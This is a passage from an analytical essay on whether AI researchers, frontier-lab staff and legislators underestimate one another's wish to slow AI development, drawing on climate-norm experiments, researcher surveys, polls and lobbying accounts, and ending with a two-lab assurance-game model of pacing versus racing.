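*Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 42 of these countries and estimated the effects of the pluralistic-ignorance message separately. The message raised belief in climate change by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale and support for climate policies by 0.6 points. Willingness to share the message rose by about 2 percentage points, and people completed 0.12 fewer pages of the tree-planting task. None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 4,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected any practically important effect on beliefs or policy support.

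Two results are more encouraging, but neither justifies much confidence without a new experiment. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the message increased tree planting once they adjusted for the time people had spent on it, since those who had already spent longer on the survey may have had less patience for the task. This analysis was exploratory, however. Acierno and colleagues found small increases in belief and policy support in "loose" cultures, which is where Gavrilets and colleagues recommend sharing accurate information. But the differences between loose and tight cultures disappeared when Acierno and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

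### When correction changes conduct

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, describe the evidence on correcting such mistakes as mixed and say that corrections tend to work best where the gap is large. That is plausible, but the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. Brazilians underestimated the consensus on climate change by 21 points, and Americans underestimated support for fighting global warming by 18. Correcting the American error raised donations, but Geiger and colleagues' message had almost no effect in Brazil or anywhere else.

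The difference may lie in how directly the information bears on the decision. The Saudi men learned that other men approved of women working, then decided whether to help their wives find work. The Americans learned that most people thought they should fight global warming, then decided how much to give to a charity that fights it. In the tournament, people learned that their compatriots considered climate change an emergency, then decided whether to sort numbers, which they might not want to do even if they believed everyone shared their alarm.

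How much an action demands of people also matters. In the 11-country experiment, only willingness to express an opinion seemed to change. The theory of pluralistic ignorance predicts a change most clearly there, because expecting disapproval is a reason to keep quiet but not much of a reason to keep eating meat. Telling staff at an AI lab that most of their colleagues want a slower pace would therefore be more likely to get those who agree to say so in a meeting than to get them to quit. The figure would also have to measure support for a slower pace and not just worry, since people like Carlos are worried and still want to race.

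People in all of these experiments could act without waiting for anyone else, but the value of a slowdown to each lab depends on what the other labs do. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* describes people as conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to contribute. Ben's doubt is also about what others will do. Andre and colleagues could correct beliefs about behaviour as well as opinion because 62% of Americans said they were already trying to fight global warming. A lab deciding whether to stop first has no such figure, because its rivals have not yet stopped.

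## What AI researchers and lab staff believe about the race and about each other

Most surveys of AI researchers reach mainly academics, who have no frontier training runs to slow down. Frontier lab staff matter more to the race, but we have much less evidence about what they think. Their opinions may differ from academics' opinions, so a survey of one group is only weak evidence about the other.

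### What NLP researchers thought their colleagues believed

Natural language processing (NLP) studies how computers can handle human language, and chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements about controversies in the field. They then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The published results cover 327 people, about 5% of all those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Nearly three quarters of the 327 were academics, and 22% worked in industry.

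Respondents misjudged each other's views most on scaling, which means making models more capable by giving them more computing power and data. They guessed on average that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. People's tendency to guess towards the middle can explain part of the gap. With a weight of 0.5 and a prior of 50%, the formula for that tendency turns a true share of 17% into a guess of 31%, which leaves 16 points unexplained. Michael and colleagues suspect that the popular discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most of the field thought.

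The respondents guessed more accurately about worry. 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, should be a priority for NLP researchers, and the guesses were split in much the same way. 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average guess was about right.

Respondents with no idea what their colleagues thought could still have guessed nearly right by choosing the middle range, because both true figures are close to 50%. The average guess for regulation was also close despite large individual errors. Nearly a third of respondents guessed that fewer than 20% would agree, but other people's higher guesses offset theirs. The respondents who guessed low could have included some supporters of regulation who thought they were almost alone.

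Some respondents were also confident without good reason. Thirty-seven percent said they were fairly or completely confident in their guesses, but the few who were completely confident missed by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident.

The survey therefore shows that AI researchers can seriously misjudge one another, but its clearest example was about a technical forecast. Someone who doubted in 2022 that scaling would be enough didn't necessarily want AI development to go slower, and may have thought there was little to slow down. Respondents who doubted that language models could understand language were also less likely to think the field was approaching AGI. Respondents didn't consistently overestimate their colleagues' optimism, either. They overestimated how many believed in scaling, but underestimated by more than 15 points the share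 who expected NLP research to be good for the world, which was 87%.

### Alignment researchers overestimated one another's alarm

Alignment researchers are probably more likely than other AI researchers to favour slowing down. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 of them, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, then how much they thought "the alignment community as a whole" agreed. Because they didn't guess what percentage of the community agreed, the answers can show whether they overestimated or underestimated agreement, but not the perception gap in percentage points.

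Respondents generally rejected the idea that alignment research and capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, are mutually exclusive, but they predicted that the community would accept it. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but thought most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

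In all three cases they overestimated how alarmed or strict their colleagues were. The argument about the AI race depends on people underestimating this. Alignment researchers may resemble the Vassar students who overestimated how liberal their college was, because the most worried members of a community known for worrying about AI may attract the most attention.

More than 60% of respondents supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This is good evidence of private concern among the people who answered, although the question combines a full pause with a drastic slowdown. AE Studio doesn't discuss whether respondents correctly guessed how many others shared this view. If they erred in the same direction as on the other questions, they would have guessed too high.

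AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two online forums where concern about AI is common. One commenter argued that the long questionnaire would have put off senior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Most were therefore unlikely to be beginners, but they may not have been typical of alignment researchers, let alone of lab staff.

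### Why surveys of worry disagree

Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions of how worried they are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Of the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% were about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common answers.

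A narrow category could miss related worries. The largest of these was alignment and control, at 4.0%. The total is at most 14% even including alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment, unspecified safety fears and the speed of development. Just 0.2% of answers were about geopolitics, the category that covered international competition over AI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) seems to describe a far more worried profession. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

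*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 experts, most of them academics. In it, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts to assess 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, but "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion,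 which is far less severe than extinction.

One person could contribute to all of these results. Suppose a university researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but she is certain that it will spread false information and worries about that more often. She has heard the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, which she thinks is absurd.

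| Question | Her answer | Where this puts her |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues: the one thing that worries her most | Misinformation | Outside the 3.4% who named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues: chance of human extinction | 10% | Among the 38–51% who gave at least 10% |
| Field: researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agree | Among the 77% |
| Field: catastrophic risks are overstated | Agree | Among the 43% |
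| Saeri and colleagues: severity of the race, from 1 to 5 | 4 | Above the average of 3.49 |

An open question shows what is on people's minds, but it doesn't count those who consider extinction the second-greatest worry. A list reminds people of dangers they would not have mentioned, which may be why the race ranks so high on the list and is almost absent from the open answers. The samples also differ, since the 272 experts included people who don't build AI. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, so the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Their final answers were therefore not independent, but the experts probably learned what the rest of the panel thought.

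Probability estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", the median answer was 5%. When they asked another group about the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of other unlikely events. These figures suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that they have a precise probability in mind.

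O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. The criticism is reasonable, but their own headline figure of 3% is also easy to misread, because it does not mean that the other 97% of AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction.

### Worry and the wish to slow down

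In the question most relevant to the argument about the AI race, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose a much slower one.

The question told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that slowing down would hand the lead to a rival. Even so, less than a majority wanted a slower pace. If "concern" means wanting a slower pace, this is strong evidence that the first premise, widespread private concern about racing, was false of published AI researchers in 2023. A researcher who kept quiet about wanting a slower pace because she thought most of the field didn't share her view would have been right about the field.

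The same researchers had reasons for wanting to continue. Most (68%) thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Although 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, they may not have wanted less work on everything else. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

A worried academic might also have been right to expect some disapproval. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may not have had fellow researchers in mind, but a colleague who raised such concerns could reasonably expect some of them to think she was confused.

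Opinions may have changed a lot since then. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years. Axios reported in September 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Researchers who underestimated progress by that much may have reconsidered how fast they want it to go. Some may now want to slow down, while others may be more excited about what AI can do.

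### What lab staff say in private and in public

Surveys that separate academia from industry still don't show what staff at frontier labs think, because most AI companies aren't frontier labs. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that academics and industry researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but only about 18 people from industry took part. The sectors differ greatly on other subjects. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry.

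*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab thought it might build one soon. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said his team had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe.

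These interviews show that some staff had serious concerns that they would share with an outsider only in confidence. But worried staff had more reason to confide in Gladstone than contented staff did, and neither the interviews nor Harris's description shows what share of staff were worried. The employees described their own labs' failings but did not estimate how many of their colleagues agreed.

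By 2026 many of these concerns were public. In their comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July request to the US government, several lab employees went further than the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one understands the stakes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at that year's World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that they would prefer a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

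This makes it harder to believe that a worried researcher at one of these labs, like the imaginary Asha, would think she was nearly alone, because she would have to overlook her own chief scientist's published views. She might still underestimate how many ordinary colleagues agree, since a leader's statement doesn't show how many of the staff share it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, apparently thought common knowledge was still lacking in July. He signed partly because the request "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That is one insider's view, and it concerns the need for ways to coordinate, not how many people want a slowdown now.

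We can't infer what most lab staff believe from who signed. By one count quoted by thezvi, about 4% of the people LinkedIn listed as staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by late July. The rest may have disagreed, feared the consequences, not heard of the request or not bothered to sign. In akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list from *Pacing the Frontier*, nearly a quarter of signatories had withheld their names. Some may have worried about what colleagues would think, and others about their managers, future employers or strangers on the internet.

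### Why worried people stay

Worried staff who have explained why they stay have mostly given reasons other than a belief that their colleagues disagree with them. If that belief were the only reason they carry on, they ought to have mentioned it.

Harris told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in Gladstone expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they spoke out publicly. They could have been right even if every colleague shared their views, because managers decide whom to consult. Someone who believes she can make a dangerous project safer also has a reason to keep her job, whatever her colleagues think.

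Two Anthropic employees reached different decisions in September 2026 despite similar fears. Jacob Coxon saw OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to build systems that might be impossible to control, and resigned rather than contribute. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but thought the company was trying its best. They seem to have disagreed about Anthropic's conduct, which a survey of their colleagues would not have settled.

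Gao's explanation is closest to that of Ben, the imaginary employee who knows his colleagues are worried but expects none of them to act. Gao's claim that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally is about what companies and countries will do, not what their employees privately want.

All of these accounts come from people who were willing to speak, at least in confidence. Someone who keeps quiet because she fears her colleagues' disapproval is unlikely to publish an essay explaining this, so the lack of such essays is not good evidence that no such people exist. People may also prefer to say that they stay for safety rather than because they enjoy the work or want the money. Each time a worried person resigns, the average level of worry among the remaining staff falls slightly.

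### The survey that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks frontier lab staff both whether they want a slower pace and how many of their colleagues they think want one. The second premise, that people underestimate how widely others share their concern, is therefore untested for lab staff, the group for whom it matters most.

Existing projects come close in some respects. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 leading experts from labs, universities and civil society to say what labs should do, and its *New Survey* reports that 51 responded. But a panel of chosen experts can't represent ordinary staff. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has invited employees of six labs to take an anonymous survey and plans to publish a report. Its stated aims are to learn how labs manage risk and how staff raise concerns, not what staff believe about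 one another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on AI's risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers at first, but perhaps also some unexpected agreement across borders.

A survey that tested the premise would need to distinguish a lab slowing down alone from all the labs slowing down together. It could ask each employee two questions:

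- Should your lab slow its development of more capable models by six months, even if its rivals do not?
- Should it do so if all the leading labs, including those in China, verifiably do the same?

Someone who answers no to the first question and yes to the second would favor slowing down if not for the race. Someone who answers no to both wants to keep the current pace for other reasons. After each question, employees would guess how many of 100 technical staff at their own lab would say yes, and how many at a rival lab. The survey should report the answers of people who build models separately, since a lab's salespeople and lawyers can do little to slow a training run.

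It should also ask people whether they have told colleagues what they think and, if not, why not. Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 technical staff favour a joint slowdown, and 300 of those wrongly think they are in the minority. If 200 of the 300 have spoken up anyway, and 50 more keep quiet only because of their manager, then at most 50 people are silent because they misjudge their colleagues. The perception gap alone would make the problem look much bigger.

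Getting people to reply would be difficult. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and O’Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%. If 8% of a lab's staff replied and 60% of them wanted a joint slowdown, the true share of staff who wanted one could be anywhere from 5% to 97%. If 80% replied, it would be between 48% and 68%. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen employees, with persistent follow-up, would therefore be more informative than a survey of thousands who chose to respond to an open link.

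An outside organisation should collect the answers and withhold results for small teams, so that respondents stay anonymous. It should commit in advance to publishing whatever it finds, because a lab might be embarrassed if most of its researchers want to slow down, and campaigners for a slowdown might be reluctant to announce that most do not.

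## What policymakers believe, and what they think others will support

Lab staff can slow only their own company, but a government can order every lab in its country to slow down at once. A legislator who wants this has to guess whether her colleagues would pass the law and whether voters would punish her for it. Only a shared mistake about colleagues would be pluralistic ignorance, because voters are not her peers. But misjudging voters could also keep her quiet, and political scientists have studied that mistake for decades.

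### Politicians misjudge their voters

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared what American politicians thought their constituents wanted with what the constituents said. In October 2014, about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, including sitting legislators, took a survey (20.8% of those invited). They estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." The true figures came from a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording.

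| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average guess | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | 36 points |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | 9 points |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | −12 points |

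On every issue, the politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than those constituents actually were. People's guesses tend towards the middle, but that can't explain why the politicians thought only a minority supported banning assault rifles when a majority did. Politicians in both parties made this error, though Republicans accounted for much of it. Politicians in very competitive districts, who had the most to lose by misjudging voters, made it too.

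These were prominent issues on which public opinion had been fairly stable, so politicians could easily have looked up the polls. Broockman and Skovron suspect politicians relied instead on the people they heard from. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted the office of their member of Congress.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior staffers in 2016 and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' views on issues such as raising the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. A member of Congress who asks her staff what voters want may therefore get a wrong answer.

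The conservative bias may not be general, though. A later study, discussed in an interview by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, found that political elites tended to believe the public agreed with them, whatever their own views. The interviewer, Matt Grossmann, noted that this was less consistent with an overall conservative bias. If elites make the same error about AI, worried legislators will tend to think that voters are worried too, and legislators who aren't worried will underestimate public concern the most.

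If politicians do rely on the people they hear from, their errors about AI will depend on who contacts them. In Britain, this is often the industry. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. In meetings at the department for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but they took the figures from government disclosures. Ministers presumably know that the industry's views are not typical of voters, but they may seldom hear from anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

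Correcting politicians' mistakes about what voters want can change how politicians act. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the district, changed how legislators voted. These results are more encouraging than those of most of the climate experiments, perhaps because a legislator who learns what her voters want has a direct interest in acting on it.

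### What voters say about the pace of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC research centre conducted in September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. An American legislator who thought most voters were content with the pace would be wrong.

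Public support for action on AI varies with the question. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the United States to set safety guardrails for AI. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything, from a label on AI-generated images to a halt in training. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about two thirds supported a bill to pause advanced AI. Few voters will have read the bill, so this figure depends on how the pollsters described it, and especially on whether they mentioned China.

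Voters are much more divided on whether to act with other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. Someone who wants AI to go slower may still oppose the kind of agreement that a joint slowdown with China would require.

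Polls commissioned by campaigners need particularly careful reading. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of the British public supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 79% supported creating an AI regulator. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, explains that ControlAI uses these figures to persuade parliamentarians. YouGov is a reputable pollster, but few people would say that companies should release products without showing they are safe. The proposals, as García Martínez summarises them, also don't mention any downside, such as waiting longer for new medicines or letting another country take the lead.

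### What legislators say about AI

Surveys of legislators are smaller, and some respondents are undecided. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous survey that 40 Ohio legislators answered in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73% thought the federal government should regulate AI, 7% preferred the states, and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, 28% chose the federal government and 40% the states. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which 73% of Democrats would be only 11 people.

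The survey's anonymity should have encouraged any legislators who privately support regulation to say so. But 38% of the legislators were undecided about whether government should use more AI, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Legislators without an opinion on these everyday uses may also lack a firm one on the pace of frontier AI development.

Members of Congress had become much more outspoken by September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, called for urgent action after Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill to pause advanced AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, called for careful policymaking to reduce the risks, but added that "we need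 AI to flourish". A few days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

None of these politicians was hiding a concern, but one sceptic would discuss Coxon only anonymously. The lawmaker, who is the most senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Preference falsification among Democrats may therefore sometimes involve sceptics keeping quiet because their most vocal colleagues are alarmed.

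Some politicians also overestimate agreement. Representative Greg Landsman told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated", but Moran's caution and the anonymous Democrat's doubts suggest that support is less uniform than that. These are only two or three people, but they show why we can't assume that legislators underestimate one another's support. Testing that would take the same paired questions that a survey of lab staff would need.

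### What politicians say in private meetings

The clearest reports of hidden concern come from people who try to persuade politicians that AI is dangerous. One of them is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests were nervous about sounding extreme. One guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that self-improving AI might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

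In this story, the guests underestimated the politician. The dinner is evidence about only one person for the first premise, that concern is widespread. It isn't evidence for the second, that people underestimate this concern, because we don't learn what the politician thought about other politicians.

Soares also reports that some members of Congress privately praised the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but none was yet willing to endorse it publicly. They might have feared what colleagues or voters would think, but it might also be that they were only being polite to an author, or found the book interesting without accepting its conclusion. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment, and that sceptics have told him politicians say what their listeners want to hear.

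Officials outside Congress may have been more willing to speak. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals for comments on the book, and five gave strong praise. Soares doesn't say how he and Yudkowsky chose whom to approach.

ControlAI's UK campaign offers better evidence because it asks politicians to take a public position. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff. ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to support a short statement. lgonza and a co-author report that 125 had done so by May 2026, 93 of them in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

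The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and urges the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. This is a weaker demand than a slowdown, since a parliamentarian could sign the statement and still want British companies to build AI as fast as the regulations allowed.

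Before the campaign, several MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". This prediction, which proved wrong, is the closest thing in the campaign's record to a second-order belief about fellow politicians. But it was about what their colleagues would sign, not what those colleagues privately thought. The MPs and staffers might have been right about their colleagues' opinions at the time and failed to foresee how persuasive the briefings would be.

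Persuasion probably did play a large part. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first year's briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. People who had barely heard of the danger can't have been hiding their fear of it, so many of the signatures must reflect newly formed opinions.

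The way support grew is harder to interpret. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters felt they were taking a bigger risk. After 40 or 50 had signed, MPs began to introduce colleagues, and others found it easier to join once they saw people they trusted on the list. This is what we would expect if some MPs had privately been worried and thought they were alone. But an MP with no previous opinion might also take an issue more seriously because a respected colleague does. García Martínez names other causes of the growth too, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

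### Why this testimony is selected

Groups that brief politicians don't meet a random sample of them. Suppose a legislature has 600 members, of whom 60 are worried about AI. A campaign emails everyone, and all 60 worried members agree to meet, along with 60 others. If the worried members then sign a statement and the rest don't, half of the politicians the campaign meets will sign, though only a tenth of the legislature is worried. ControlAI's actual signing rate, among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met, was about 48.5%.

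That example makes the unlikely assumption that the meetings change nobody's mind, but it shows that a high success rate is weak evidence about the views of members who never replied. The signatories are about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, according to lgonza and the co-author's figures. Some of the other 91% may agree with the statement, since ControlAI has not met most of them.

Politeness is a second filter. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians rarely tell visitors their ideas are stupid, and so gives more weight to actions such as signing or arranging introductions. This is sensible, and it means the signatures are better evidence than the private praise for Soares's book.

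The people telling these stories also choose which ones to tell. Soares wants other advocates to speak more boldly, so he has more reason to describe a dinner where the politician turned out to be worried than one where the politician was uninterested. He can't share the details of these dinners, so his accounts are hard to check. Both groups are fairly open about these limits, and their reports are still good evidence that some politicians are more worried than their public statements suggest. But we can't tell from them whether these politicians make up a large part of a legislature or only a small group.

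### After the midterm elections

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and several politicians have since presented AI as an urgent priority. Newsweek reports that Sanders told CNN his Senate colleagues were "beginning to wake up". In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails at the polls and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

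The election is weaker evidence about AI than this suggests. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without having an opinion about how fast AI should advance. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but even more said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

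Politicians could have become more open for several reasons. Some may have been worried for years and now feel safe saying so. Others may have changed their minds after Coxon's warning. New members may hold different views from those they replaced. An anonymous survey of the same legislators before and after the election could distinguish these explanations. If their private answers stayed the same while their speeches changed, they had been hiding their concern.

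Without such a survey, the timing suggests that hidden concern is not the main explanation. The surge in Congress began in September, within days of Coxon's resignation, when members had new information to react to. Many Democrats were already saying then that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Now that they have won it, they have a new practical reason to talk about AI legislation, whatever they used to think of their colleagues' views.

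They also have to get a law past the president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects President Trump to veto the "heavy-handed" regulation that members of the new Congress want, and sees this as a chance for lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The day after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might win 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override.

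Legislators' mistakes about their colleagues' views could matter a great deal. Suppose 40 House Republicans would privately like to override a veto of a bill to slow AI, but each thinks only five others would. None wants to defy the president in a vote they expect to lose, so the override fails although the votes for it exist. If only five actually supported an override, the Democrats would be right to give up on it and negotiate a bill that Trump would sign.

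## Whether mistaken beliefs or real incentives keep the race going

The 40 House Republicans in that example would change their votes if they learned the truth, because each wants to override the veto as long as enough others do. But an AI lab that learned its rival was about to slow down might either slow down too or take the chance to win the race. Revealing hidden agreement therefore helps only if labs would respond by slowing down.

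### When beliefs decide

Suppose two labs, North and South, each decide once whether to pace or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how good each outcome is for North, counting both profit and danger. South's payoffs mirror North's, and the numbers are invented.

| | South paces | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North paces | 10 | 0 |
| North races | 7 | 4 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other, and prefers racing otherwise. Some writers call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

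Let *p* be the probability, in North's opinion, that South will pace. Pacing then gives North 10*p* on average, and racing gives it 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Pacing is better when

10*p* > 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > (4 − 0) / ((10 − 7) + (4 − 0)) = 4/7 ≈ 57%.

Compared with matching South's choice, North loses 4 − 0 = 4 by pacing when South races and 10 − 7 = 3 by racing when South paces.

If North thinks there is a 40% chance that South will pace, it expects 4 from pacing and 5.2 from racing, so it races. But if the true chance is 70%, pacing is worth 7 and racing 6.1, so North would have paced had it known the correct figure. A correction from 20% to 50% would not have changed its decision, because racing is the better choice whenever the chance is below 57%.

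South's decision may also depend on its guess about North. If South also guesses 40%, it will race, and North's pessimism will turn out to be right even if both labs would have liked to pace. So learning what South wants may not be enough for North unless South also knows what North wants, and so on.

### When payoffs decide

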